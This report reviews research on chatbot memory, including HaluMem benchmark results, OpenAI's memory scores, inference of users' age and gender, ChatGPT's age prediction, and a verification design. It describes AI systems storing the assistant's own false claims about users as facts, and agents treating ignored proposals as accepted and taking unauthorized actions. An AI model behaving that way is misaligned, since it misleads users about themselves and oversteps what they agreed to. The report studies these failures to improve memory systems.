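| Memobase, medium | 14.55% | 80.78% | 35.33% | 29.97% | 34.71% |
| MemOS, medium | 74.07% | 44.94% | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% |
| Mem0, long | 3.23% | 87.65% | 28.11% | 17.29% | 54.60% |
| MemOS, long | 81.90% | 28.85% | 64.44% | 16.61% | 18.95% |

Mem0 answered 19.17 percent of the questions on the medium test wrongly. That figure understates the risk to someone who gets an answer, because Mem0 often gave none. If we exclude missing and incomplete answers, the wrong share is 19.17 / (53.02 + 19.17), or about 27 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for MemOS and 46 percent for Memobase.

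Mem0's resistance of 56.8 percent means it stored the other 43.2 percent of the distractors. That is about 1,144 false claims, or 57 per user, all of which came from the assistant.

MemOS stored 74 percent of what it should have, compared with 15 percent for Memobase, but it also stored 55 percent of the distractors, compared with Memobase's 19 percent. Chen and colleagues blame the low resistance to distractors on storing too much without filtering. MemOS wrote 71,793 entries on the medium test, nearly five times the number of reference entries.

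Despite its high resistance, Memobase had the largest share of wrong answers of any system on the medium test. It stored so few facts that the answering model probably had to guess or rely on an entry that only partly fitted the question. Storing less is not enough on its own to reduce false statements about users.

Testing only final answers can miss errors in stored memories, as MemOS's results on the long test show. Its share of correct answers fell by less than 3 points, and its share of wrong answers rose by less than 2. But it stored 71 percent of the distractors, up from 55 percent, even though the added material was about mathematics and general knowledge, not the users. Mem0's resistance to distractors instead rose to 88 percent, but only because it had nearly stopped storing anything.

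### Why low update error rates are not reassuring

All six systems wrongly changed fewer than 2 percent of the facts they should have updated, and Mem0 wrongly changed only 0.45 percent. Taken alone, this looks like the best result in the study.

HaluMem counts an update as wrong only if the system writes a new entry with a factual mistake. If a user moves from Berlin to Hamburg and the system does nothing, HaluMem counts that as an omission, even though the stored memory "lives in Berlin" is now false. Mem0 made only 25.5 percent of the updates correctly and missed 74 percent. Memobase missed 94 percent, and about 10 percent of the updates it did make were wrong (0.55 / 5.75).

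The omission rate isn't the rate of outdated memories either. Chen and colleagues think most omissions happened because the system had never stored the original fact, so there was nothing to go out of date. The true number of outdated entries is between the two figures, but the study gives no way to determine it. To find it, a developer would have to count the old entries that remain after a change.

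### How far to trust the numbers

HaluMem's conversations are synthetic, and the distractors are much more regular than anything in ordinary use, with about 132 per user, or nearly two per session. The 43 percent rate for Mem0 therefore applies only when the assistant has said something false about the user and the user has let it pass. HaluMem doesn't measure how often real assistants do that. *MemAudit* also relies on invented users and warns against assuming its results cover all real behavior, especially that of people who switch languages, guard their privacy or change their circumstances quickly.

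Eight annotators checked 700 sessions, more than half of the medium set, and judged 95.7 percent of the reference entries and questions correct. That is good for generated data, but roughly one item in 23 was faulty, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between systems near the top of the scale means little.

The annotators reviewed the dataset, but GPT-4o scored the systems. GPT-4o had also helped write the user profiles, and it produced the answers. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) points out that every HaluMem measure depends on a language model as judge. The paper mainly uses LongMemEval instead, partly for that reason and partly because HaluMem is expensive to run.

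Under its instructions, the judge counts an entry as supported if either the user or the assistant states it in the dialogue, so "Mark supported the user" can earn full marks for accuracy while failing the resistance test. For recall, the judge is supposed to give credit for a correct fact even if the store also contains its opposite, and only note the conflict. A system could therefore score well on both accuracy and recall and still tell users false things about themselves.

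Six of the nine authors work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, and MemOS came first in recall, updating and answering. The authors published their data and code, and they plainly reported MemOS's poor resistance, which a purely promotional paper would probably have left out. But they also chose the measures and configured their competitors' products. For example, Memobase's interface limits how much text it can return for each question, and the authors set that limit at 500 tokens.

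### Newer results

Several groups have since run their own systems on the medium test. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from MemTensor, trained a small model to decide what to store. The model reached a recall of 96.57 percent, but its resistance was 19.18 percent, which means it stored about four in five distractors. It still scored 92 percent for accuracy, as the judge's instructions would allow. The paper's results table marks lower resistance as better, the reverse of HaluMem's definition, so a reader could easily mistake the weakest result for a strength.

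The same model tied for the best LongMemEval score in that paper, at 83 percent. One type of LongMemEval question is about what the assistant said, which rewards systems that store the assistant's statements. MemReader answered 73 percent of those questions correctly, while Mem0 and Memobase answered 27 and 23 percent. But Mem0 and Memobase were much better at resisting distractors, probably because they store less of what the assistant says. Storing the assistant's words does no harm if the entry records who said them, but neither test checks whether it does.

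*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a system can remember more without storing more falsehoods. Its system, MOSAIC, compares new information with existing entries before saving it. On the medium test, MOSAIC had a recall of 83.94 percent and a resistance of 69.68 percent, both better than Mem0 and MemOS. It answered 73.10 percent of questions correctly and 10.17 percent wrongly, so about 12 percent of its attempted answers were wrong. On the long test, its resistance fell to 35.58 percent.

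Part of MOSAIC's lead may come from a newer language model. Zhao and colleagues ran their system on a Qwen model from February 2026 and copied the competitors' scores from the HaluMem paper. Kang and colleagues list identical scores for those systems, as does *TRUSTMEM* (2026). The 56.8 percent for Mem0 therefore comes from a single round of testing, and Mem0 may have changed since.

Some papers don't report resistance. *MemGuard* reports an accuracy of 89.53 percent on HaluMem but no resistance score. *TRUSTMEM* also omits it and reports only 6.07 percent wrong answers, which would be the best result here if the row added up to 100 percent. Its correct, wrong and missing answers total about 74 percent, so the low error rate is unreliable until the other 26 percent is explained. The paper's examples are more useful. In one, a memory system read a list of sample commands, such as "add new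 email to contacts", and stored them as things the user had done.

More benchmarks now test the steps separately. *MemOps* (2026) checks whether a system recognizes when a memory operation is needed, performs it, and later applies the result. *EvalMem* (2026) also evaluates single operations. HaluMem's questions come soon after the relevant session, so they can miss an entry that a later rewrite corrupts. *Route to Remember* (2026) repeats the same questions up to 80 sessions later and reports each interval separately, because systems forget at different speeds. For a product that keeps revising its memories of the user in the background, as ChatGPT now does, the delayed score is probably more realistic.

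### OpenAI's own scores

None of these results covers the current ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following their preferences, and staying up to date. It compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports from OpenAI's charts that factual recall rose from 41.5 percent in 2024 to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The preference score rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. These are large improvements on a system whose saved memories could contradict one another. The technology site Thurrott quotes an OpenAI FAQ that gives the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

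ChatGPT still fails to answer about one in four time-sensitive prompts correctly, and the scores don't distinguish between forgetting a fact and getting it wrong. If ChatGPT fails to use the user's camera model in a shopping question, it may have given generic advice or recommended parts for a camera the user doesn't own. This difference matters considerably to users, but OpenAI publishes no breakdown of the failures, including the 17.2 percent in factual recall.

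All three evaluations also use prompts that call for memory, so they don't cover unprompted mentions, such as a chatbot bringing up night shifts when someone asks for an exercise plan. They also don't report what share of the stored profile is true. A system could improve on all three scores and still make more unprompted false statements if it brought up the user's life more often.

### An audit for developers

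A developer who can read the memory store can measure much of this directly. The first step is to draw 400 entries at random, one per user, from users who have agreed to let staff read their chats. For each entry, a reviewer finds the message that first established the claim and answers four questions:

1. Did the user state the whole claim or explicitly endorse it? This is the rule in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), which otherwise attributes the claim to the assistant. The accountant's "Yes, that schedule works" would not count as endorsing the night shifts.
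2. Is the claim about the user, and not a relative, a client or a character in a story?
3. Is the entry as cautious as the message? *DyadMem* (2026) requires entries to keep negations, conditions and doubts, and never to turn "plans to do" into "has done". A passing remark shouldn't become a lasting trait either, which happened in most of the notes in *Remembered as Brief*.
4. Do the user's later messages leave the entry standing?

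An entry fails if the answer to any question is no. Suppose 52 of the 400 fail, which is 13 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share that failed and n is the number of entries. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/400), or about 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 10 and 16 percent. With 100 entries, the margin would be 6.6 points. At three minutes per entry, checking 400 entries takes 20 hours.

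Taking one entry per user matters because errors in one person's entries tend to occur together. If the developer took 20 entries from each of 20 users and the correlation between errors within a user were only 0.1, the 400 entries would give about as much precision as 138 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 5.6 points. The drawback of taking one entry per user is that every user counts equally, however many entries they have. A second reviewer should label at least 100 of the same entries. If a language model does the labeling, the developer should first check it against those human labels.

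This part of the audit checks entries only against the chats. The developer can also show the 400 users their entries and ask whether they are true. Not everyone will reply, and people who have noticed mistakes may be more likely to reply, so it is better to report these answers separately.

A sample of stored entries also can't show what the system left out or how many false claims it resisted. To measure both, the developer can write 200 test conversations and run each in a fresh account. In each conversation, the user plainly states one fact, and the assistant makes one false claim that the user ignores. Recall is the share of facts stored, and resistance is the share of false claims not stored. If the system stores 86 of the 200 false claims, its rate of storing false claims is 43 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The developer should always publish recall and resistance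 together.

The last test covers unprompted claims. The developer sends 300 ordinary requests, such as for an exercise plan or a gift idea, from separate accounts whose facts are known, and a reviewer marks every false statement the answers make about the user. If 6 answers contain a false statement, the rate is 2 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 4 percent. The developer can send the same requests with memory off to estimate how many of those claims the model would have made anyway.

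## When a guess about the user is stated as fact

An audit that checks each memory entry against the user's own words will reject every attribute the system inferred, even the correct ones, because the user never stated them. Many of these guesses are useful. If someone is clearly asking beginner questions about Python, a chatbot can explain more without first asking about their experience. Problems start when the system treats its guess as something the user said.

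*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) splits the process into two steps: the system picks out facts in what the user wrote, then draws conclusions that the text doesn't contain. The accountant did ask about shift rosters and drug names, but "nurse" came from the model's general knowledge of who tends to ask about them.

### Where the guesses come from

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves but rarely state their age or gender. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages sent to ChatGPT. Personal information appeared in 34.5 percent of them. Of those messages, a quarter concerned work or education, but only 1.5 percent gave the user's age and 0.3 percent their gender. A system that needs someone's age therefore usually has to estimate it from topics, vocabulary and tone.

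A chatbot can guess facts about a user from account data. An IP address suggests a country, and the hours when someone is active suggest a time zone and perhaps a school schedule. These clues can mislead, for instance when a user travels or shares the account.

Chatbots save some of their guesses about users to memory. In the ChatGPT study by Zannettou and colleagues, the AI judge classed 14 percent of the memory entries as logically inferred. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy through the day, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. That inference is reasonable, but he might have wanted the meals only for one busy week.

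A guess can also affect an answer without the system writing it down. While a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information about the writer. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read a user's likely age, gender, education and social class from the activations of an open Llama 2 chat model. They displayed the results on a dashboard beside the chat, and when users changed a setting there, the model's answers changed too. Clearing the memory wouldn't remove such a guess, because the model makes it again from the text of each conversation.

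Guessing a writer's traits from text is much older than chatbots. Zaman and Garimella cite early studies that inferred the age, gender and personality of bloggers and social media users from their word choice and style. Those methods needed a classifier trained for the purpose. By 2023, Staab and colleagues had shown that general-purpose language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit posts with high accuracy.

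### How often the guesses are right

For the newer study, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their full ChatGPT histories in February 2026 and reported their age group and country. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an older open model, to guess details about the users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1.

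The language model was far better at guessing countries than a conventional classifier that used measurable features of the data, but hardly better at guessing ages. It scored 0.86 to the classifier's 0.52 for country, 0.76 to 0.64 for gender, and 0.51 to 0.48 for age group.

It was much more accurate for some groups than for others. It correctly identified 89 percent of the men but mistook 46 percent of the 360 women for men. It guessed the right country for 95 percent of the users in India, 75 percent of those in Nigeria and 53 percent of those in Pakistan. In 113 of the 124 cases where it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group.

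The model's stated reasons suggest why it made these errors. In a sample of 600, it often treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill or fluent English as a sign of a Westerner, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but these explanations fit the errors. The model would probably mistake a woman in Lahore who writes good English and asks about Linux for a young Western man, and might then give her the wrong tax rules.

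Zaman and Garimella also report that most of the signal for gender and country was present in the first 5 percent of a history. Their measure of how much text the model needed leaves out users for whom it never settled on the right answer, so the result doesn't show that the model identifies everyone quickly. The model in the study had also been told to guess, whereas a chatbot helping with a spreadsheet may never state a guess about gender. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of demographic guesses from questions alone, found that models made them at nearly the same rate across six subject areas, though the models differed considerably from one another.

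Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gives a reason to doubt that developers can use a model's confidence to decide which of its guesses to keep. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered a question about happiness by hand. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence. In a separate test, the models estimated the writers' ages without seeing the options. Lee counted an estimate for the youngest writer as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

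| Model | All three writers: correct matches | Stated confidence | 17-year-old: correct matches | 17-year-old: correct free estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third right. A developer who stored only guesses with at least 80 percent confidence would probably keep most of DeepSeek's wrong guesses and discard many of Claude's right ones. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. After Lee revealed the answers, DeepSeek often explained that it had relied on stereotypes.

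Lee chose texts that defy expectations. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Three texts are too few to estimate how often models misjudge people in general, but the results show that a model can be confident and wrong about someone who doesn't write the way people their age are expected to. Lee also tried adding one sentence telling the models to consider that writers adapt to their audience. It raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another's close to perfect, but the three weakest models didn't measurably improve.

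A chatbot doesn't have the three options either. It has to make the free estimate, and even the best model in the test failed at that two times out of three.

### The profile of Simon Willison

The profile that ChatGPT printed for Willison in May 2025 mixed guesses with facts. Much of it came directly from his account or messages, such as his name, subscription plan and the town he had mentioned in several chats.

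Other lines were conclusions. The profile called Willison an avid birdwatcher after he had discussed pelican migration and asked for pelican jokes. It presented a habit as a rule when it stated that he "always expects practical and actionable content" beneath a playful tone. It also listed a recurring interest in environmental impact, which seems a fair inference, since he had compared the carbon footprints of AI models, electric vehicles and touring orchestras.

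Willison didn't call any of these conclusions false, though he said he had interests besides pelicans. He also used Claude more than ChatGPT, so the profile drew on a minority of his chatbot conversations. A profile based on such a sample can give a poor idea of the person even if every statement in it is accurate.

The profile contained one impossible statement, that he had been active on "2 days in the last 1 day". It also listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad, without giving the criteria. The lines about his location and birdwatching were both inferences, but only the one about his location included a warning that it might be wrong.

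Willison's main objection would have applied even if every line of the profile had been true. He didn't want his experiments with dogs in pelican costumes to influence his work, and he could no longer choose which old chats affected new ones. He had also worried that silly requests, such as asking the chatbot to be a Russian walrus, would have too much influence, but he was a little reassured to see that the profile recorded them as playfulness. He proposed a memory confined to a single project, and OpenAI released one that August.

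### How a guess hardens

Suppose a user organizing a trip for a colleague asks a chatbot, "What can someone with Crohn's disease eat before a long flight?" The chatbot stores "User has Crohn's disease." A month later, she asks for a restaurant and it replies, "Since you have Crohn's, I've left out the places with spicy food." This example is invented, but there is evidence for each step.

The chatbot first infers, on weak evidence, that a user who asks about a disease has it. Suppose that 1 percent of users have the disease and that 30 percent of them ask about it in a given month, compared with 2 percent of other users, who ask for relatives, colleagues or coursework. Out of 10,000 users, 30 with the disease and 198 without it would ask. A user who asks would then have only a 13 percent chance of having the disease, even though users with the disease are 15 times as likely to ask.

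Zannettou and colleagues found health information in the stored ChatGPT memories of 35 percent of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. Some of those participants had presumably told ChatGPT about their health, so the figure doesn't show how many entries were guesses.

When a chatbot saves a guess about the user to memory, the saved version can lose the signs of doubt. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites earlier work in which 55 percent of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the signs that the claim was uncertain or secondhand, compared with 7 percent of entries drawn from business email. Chatbots mostly deal with casual conversation, where this loss was more common.

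A later model then acts on the entry. *Manufactured Confidence* tested this with decisions about computer access, which make reliance on a memory easy to see. In one test, someone mentioned in passing that Alice had become an administrator, which was true at the time but later went out of date. Two memory products recorded the remark as plain fact in all four sessions that contained no correction, and the model that read their entries wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the same session contained a correction, both products updated the entry and the model wrongly granted none. Keeping a hedge in the entry can also help. Models that granted 81 percent of requests on a flat statement granted between 0 and 40 percent when the text said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, though "reportedly" had little effect on most of them. Access requests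 are very different from restaurant recommendations, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how often chatbots will misstate an illness.

The user could still stop the error by objecting when she reads about a disease she doesn't have, but people often don't object. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), participants talked with an assistant under instructions not to state certain facts about themselves. After 30 sessions, the assistant could still infer three to six of eight attributes correctly. It mentioned such attributes about four times as often when it had memory, and participants left most of the mentions uncorrected. Some of the mentions were true and needed no correction, but a user may also ignore a false one because she only wants a restaurant recommendation. A system can't distinguish between these two kinds of silence, so it shouldn't count either as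 confirmation.

Users may not find the guess by checking their memory settings. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to five assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the memory settings showed about 20 percent fewer attributes than the assistants could later reproduce.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Of the attributes inferred about ChatGPT users, age has the most visible consequences for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that a model would estimate which consumer accounts belonged to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August the company has automatically placed users the system estimates to be under 18 in a separate version with stronger protections.

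ChatGPT's age prediction system looks at the topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use their account and the account's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate of the user's age can change over time and can override the date of birth given at sign-up. When the system isn't confident, it defaults to the safer version.

If the system misclassifies an adult as a minor, the adult keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Until they do, ChatGPT limits graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play, among other things, and shows no ads. To remove these restrictions, the adult has to send a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

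ChatGPT's guess about a user's age is handled better than most guesses, because the user is told about it, can see the category in the settings and has a way to overrule it. But a user whose age the system got wrong must provide more personal data to prove it, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults objected for that reason. Verification also isn't available to every account.

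OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. A Wall Street Journal report, as summarized in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, said the system classed minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. The Journal's report gives no rate for adults classed as minors.

That missing number matters because adults greatly outnumber minors. The following calculation is hypothetical. It assumes a billion users, 100 million of them minors, and a system that catches 88 percent of the minors. If *f* is the share of adults it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is:

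900*f* / (900*f* + 88)

| Assumed share of adults flagged | Adults in the teen version | Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 12% | 108 million | 55% |

If the system misclassified adults as often as it does minors, most of the people it flagged would be adults. The true error rate for adults may be well below 12 percent, and minors who give their real age don't depend on the prediction. But even a 1 percent error rate would affect 9 million adults. For a given model, OpenAI can usually catch more minors only by flagging more adults, so it is hard to judge the system by the share of minors it misses without also knowing the share of adults it flags.

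Outside tests suggest that ChatGPT can miss obvious cases of a teen using an adult account. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may have behaved like adults in other ways, such as the hours they kept, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT misses real teens. It suggests that what users say about their age in a chat may count for less than the account's history, although their own statement is usually the better evidence.

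The system can also move a teenager to the adult version by mistake. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells parents that only the teenager can verify their age and get the protections back. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so.

### Three policies

The strongest argument for inference is that asking doesn't always work. A 14-year-old who has claimed to be 25 will probably claim it again. For ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, inference is also more convenient than making users fill in a form first. But the errors fall mostly on people who don't fit the model's assumptions. Even accurate guesses can do harm, because systems may build up profiles that users can't inspect, correct or opt out of, as *DAIQ* warns.

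One policy is not to infer personal attributes. Nobody can fully enforce it, because a model's activations may contain a guess regardless of its instructions. A company can still forbid the chatbot to state or store certain attributes unless the user has volunteered them. This would have spared the woman with the colleague. An actual Crohn's patient would have to mention the disease herself to benefit, but that seems a small burden compared with a false diagnosis. The policy can't protect children who lie about their age.

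Another option is for the chatbot to guess without storing the guess. This suits guesses about how much to explain or which language to answer in, where a mistake results in one awkward reply. The error ends with the conversation, but the same cues may produce it again in the next one, and a chatbot that can search old chats may rebuild the whole guess from them. Because the guess isn't stored, the user has no entry to find or delete.

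The last option is to store the guess with a label and ask before relying on it. The entry might read "asked about food for someone with Crohn's; unclear who". Kwon found that doubt survives compression about 15 percentage points more often in a labeled field than in a bracketed aside. When she next asks for a restaurant, the chatbot can ask whether anyone in the party has dietary needs, which settles the matter without suggesting a diagnosis. Asking too often would annoy people, and some would agree without reading, so the system should ask only about guesses that would change its answer.

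For lasting facts such as a job or a home town, asking is usually the best of the three policies. The first policy is the right one for health, religion and sexuality, whatever legal status the GDPR gives to inferences, because a wrong guess does more harm and even a right one may be unwelcome. None of the three works well for age, because a company that wants to protect minors has to infer it, keep the result and act on it without the user's agreement. Such a company should also publish how often it is wrong about both adults and minors.

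## Designing a memory that checks what it stores

A chatbot needs to record where a guess came from so that it can ask about the guess before relying on it. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that saves the user's message before deriving facts from it and links each fact to its message. If the model misreads the message, the original is still there to check. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) explains that when a memory keeps a conclusion but drops the material behind it, nobody can work out the right answer from what is left.

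The design below follows a piece of information from the user's message to the chatbot's answer. Its parts come from several systems, which different groups built and tested separately.

### From message to entry

The system should store every entry with the exact words it relied on, who wrote them, and when. It should also record how the claim arose, because that determines what the chatbot may do with it.

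| Status | Example | What the chatbot may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The user wrote last month that she is an accountant | Treat it as a fact about her |
| Confirmed | The chatbot asked whether she trains on Tuesdays, and she said yes | Treat it as a fact, but only as far as her answer went |
| Inferred | Her questions suggest that she is new to running | Explain more, but ask before saying so |
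| About someone else | Her brother is a nurse | Use it only when he is the subject |

Software should record who sent each message when it arrives, because models are unreliable at working this out later. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words a user had supplied. At first, the models recognized their own words almost perfectly. After a delay, that advantage disappeared, and they became somewhat better at recognizing the user's.

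The system should not store a claim about the user if the assistant is its only source. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without this rule. It uses pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user accepts the proposal in one history and ignores it in the other. Two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored some of the ignored proposals and recorded 86 to 100 percent of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. The study tested proposals rather than claims about the user's life, but if an assistant mentions "your night shifts" and the user doesn't respond, an agent could store that as a fact in the same way.

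Keeping the whole conversation doesn't solve this. When the models in the study could read the full history, 71 percent of their errors occurred even though the evidence was available to them. An explicit label helped one model much more. With its reasoning mode on, a DeepSeek model handled both histories of a pair correctly 7 percent of the time when it saw only the proposal, and 73 percent when it was also told whether the user had accepted. A Gemini model stayed near zero with or without the label, so it is safer to enforce the rule in ordinary code than to rely on the model to use the label correctly.

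Chen and colleagues built such a safeguard. It keeps a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, how far it extends and which messages prove it. It checks this ledger before the agent does anything consequential. With LangMem as the memory system, unauthorized actions fell from 44 to 8 percent for a Qwen model and from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek. The Qwen agent still handled only 51 percent of the pairs fully correctly, and the DeepSeek agent only 36 percent.

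A chatbot sometimes needs to remember its own words, for instance when a user asks which running shoes it recommended in March. The system can store the recommendation as something the assistant said, in a separate category that it never treats as evidence about the user.

### Testing the entry against the message

The system should test whether the quoted message supports a candidate entry before storing it. Joshi uses four tests: the entry's wording must overlap enough with the message; exact values, such as dates and amounts, must match; the person the claim is about must appear in the message or already be on record in the system; and any negation or doubt must be preserved. In an audit, these tests rejected 11 of 132 candidates, mostly because the overlap was too small or the model had invented a value. This rejection rate does not measure the tests' accuracy.

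Tests based on wording can miss a fact stored about the wrong person. "My brother is a nurse" and "User is a nurse" share most of their words, and the user is presumably always someone the system has on record. To catch this error, the system needs a model that checks whether the second sentence follows from the first.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a check of this kind. The check has a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available text supports a candidate, and stores the candidate only if the average is at least 0.7. Half of the candidates in each test were false. On synthetic data built from five short, unambiguous texts, the check reduced the share of stored candidates that were false from 50 to 1.2 percent and rejected no true ones.

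The check did much worse on real conversations, where Zhang and Li planted false details in the dialogue itself and the check compared each new claim with what the memory already held. On conversations from LoCoMo, the false share fell only to 34.1 percent, and the check rejected 42 percent of the true facts. On a set of shorter conversations called MSC, the false share fell to 36.7 percent, and the check rejected 7 percent of the true facts. Zhang and Li attribute the difference in rejections to people stating facts outright in MSC, while facts in LoCoMo are often implied or spread over many messages. The two tests had only 50 and 41 pairs of true and false claims, so small differences between their results mean little.

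When an error could do real harm, the system should ask the user even if the entry passes. This applies to allergies, medication and anything that would go into an official form. The question should mention the source without suggesting an answer: "In March you asked about sleeping during the day. Was that for you or for someone else?"

### How much a check helps

Suppose a model proposes 200 entries, 20 of them false, and a check catches 90 percent of the false entries but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true ones. That leaves 180 × 0.95 = 171 true entries and 20 × 0.10 = 2 false ones, so the false share falls from 10 percent to 2/173, or about 1.2 percent.

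A user has a whole profile, though, not a single entry. If a share *p* of the stored entries is false and errors are independent, the chance that a profile of *n* entries contains at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With the check, the chance that a profile of 30 entries contains at least one false entry is 1 − (171/173)^30, or about 30 percent. Without it, the chance is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. The check removes nine false entries in ten, but to bring the chance below 5 percent, no more than about one stored entry in 600 could be false.

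The check in this example is also better than the ones Zhang and Li measured on real conversations. The table applies their results to the same 200 candidates. The shares of false entries caught are calculated from the figures they report.

| Check | False entries caught | True entries rejected | True entries stored | False entries stored | Chance of an error in 30 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
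| None | 0% | 0% | 180 | 20 | 96% |
| Hypothetical check | 90% | 5% | 171 | 2 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3, LoCoMo | 84% | 32% | 122 | 3 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5, LoCoMo | 70% | 42% | 104 | 6 | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5, MSC | 46% | 7% | 167 | 11 | 85% |

Newer models have overtaken these open models, and a planted contradiction is a different problem from a misread message, so a current product might do considerably better. A developer still shouldn't assume 90 percent without measuring it. In practice, errors cluster in some people's profiles, so fewer profiles have errors, but each of those has more.

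With Llama 3.3, the check would stop 17 false facts but also discard 58 true ones. Losing those true facts does less damage here than in most systems, because the messages they came from are still in storage and the chatbot can search them when a question calls for it.

The same formula shows why the chatbot should use few entries at a time. If it uses 3 entries instead of all 30 to write an exercise plan, the chance that at least one of them is false falls from 30 percent to about 3 percent.

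### When facts change

On January 10, a user says she lives in Berlin. On October 12, she mentions that she moved to Hamburg on September 1. If the system overwrites "Berlin" with "Hamburg", it loses the record that she lived in Berlin and the explanation for its Berlin recommendations that autumn.

It is better to keep the old entry but mark it as out of date. Each entry needs four dates: when the fact began to hold, when it stopped, when the system recorded it, and when the system stopped relying on it. The Berlin entry stopped being true on September 1, but the system relied on it until October 12. If she asks where she was living on September 15, the answer is Hamburg. If she asks why the chatbot suggested a Berlin gym that day, the dates show that the system hadn't yet recorded her move.

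The memory also has to distinguish changes from corrections. If a user says "I've moved," it should add an end date to the old entry, whereas "I never lived in Berlin" means the entry was always false. If the message doesn't make clear which the user means and the difference matters, the chatbot should ask.

Some entries, such as a remark about one stressful week, need an end date when they are stored. Plans need particular care because the user may cancel them without saying so. If the user cancels a trip, "planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" stays true, but the "went to Singapore" that OpenAI's system writes once the date has passed is false.

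When two entries conflict, fixed rules are easier to audit than a model's judgment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply theirs in a set order:

1. If the two values held at different times, both stay.
2. If the new value comes from a process that started before the existing value was saved, the system rejects it, however trustworthy its source.
3. Otherwise, the value from the more authoritative source wins.
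4. If two different sources have equal authority, the system sets the new value aside for the user to review.

The second rule matters for any chatbot that rewrites its memories in the background. Suppose a rewrite starts at noon by reading the user's old chats, she corrects the job listed in her memories at 12:05, and the rewrite finishes at 12:10. Without the rule, the rewrite would replace her correction with the old job.

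Li and colleagues tested the whole system on 90 tasks they had written themselves, 60 of which contained a trap such as an outdated update. The system was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of the five models. The tasks involved agents taking actions such as refunds, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would suit casual conversation.

Explicit corrections are probably the easiest conflicts to handle. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which studied how memory makes models agree with users' mistakes, found that every system it tested responded strongly when the user admitted the error.

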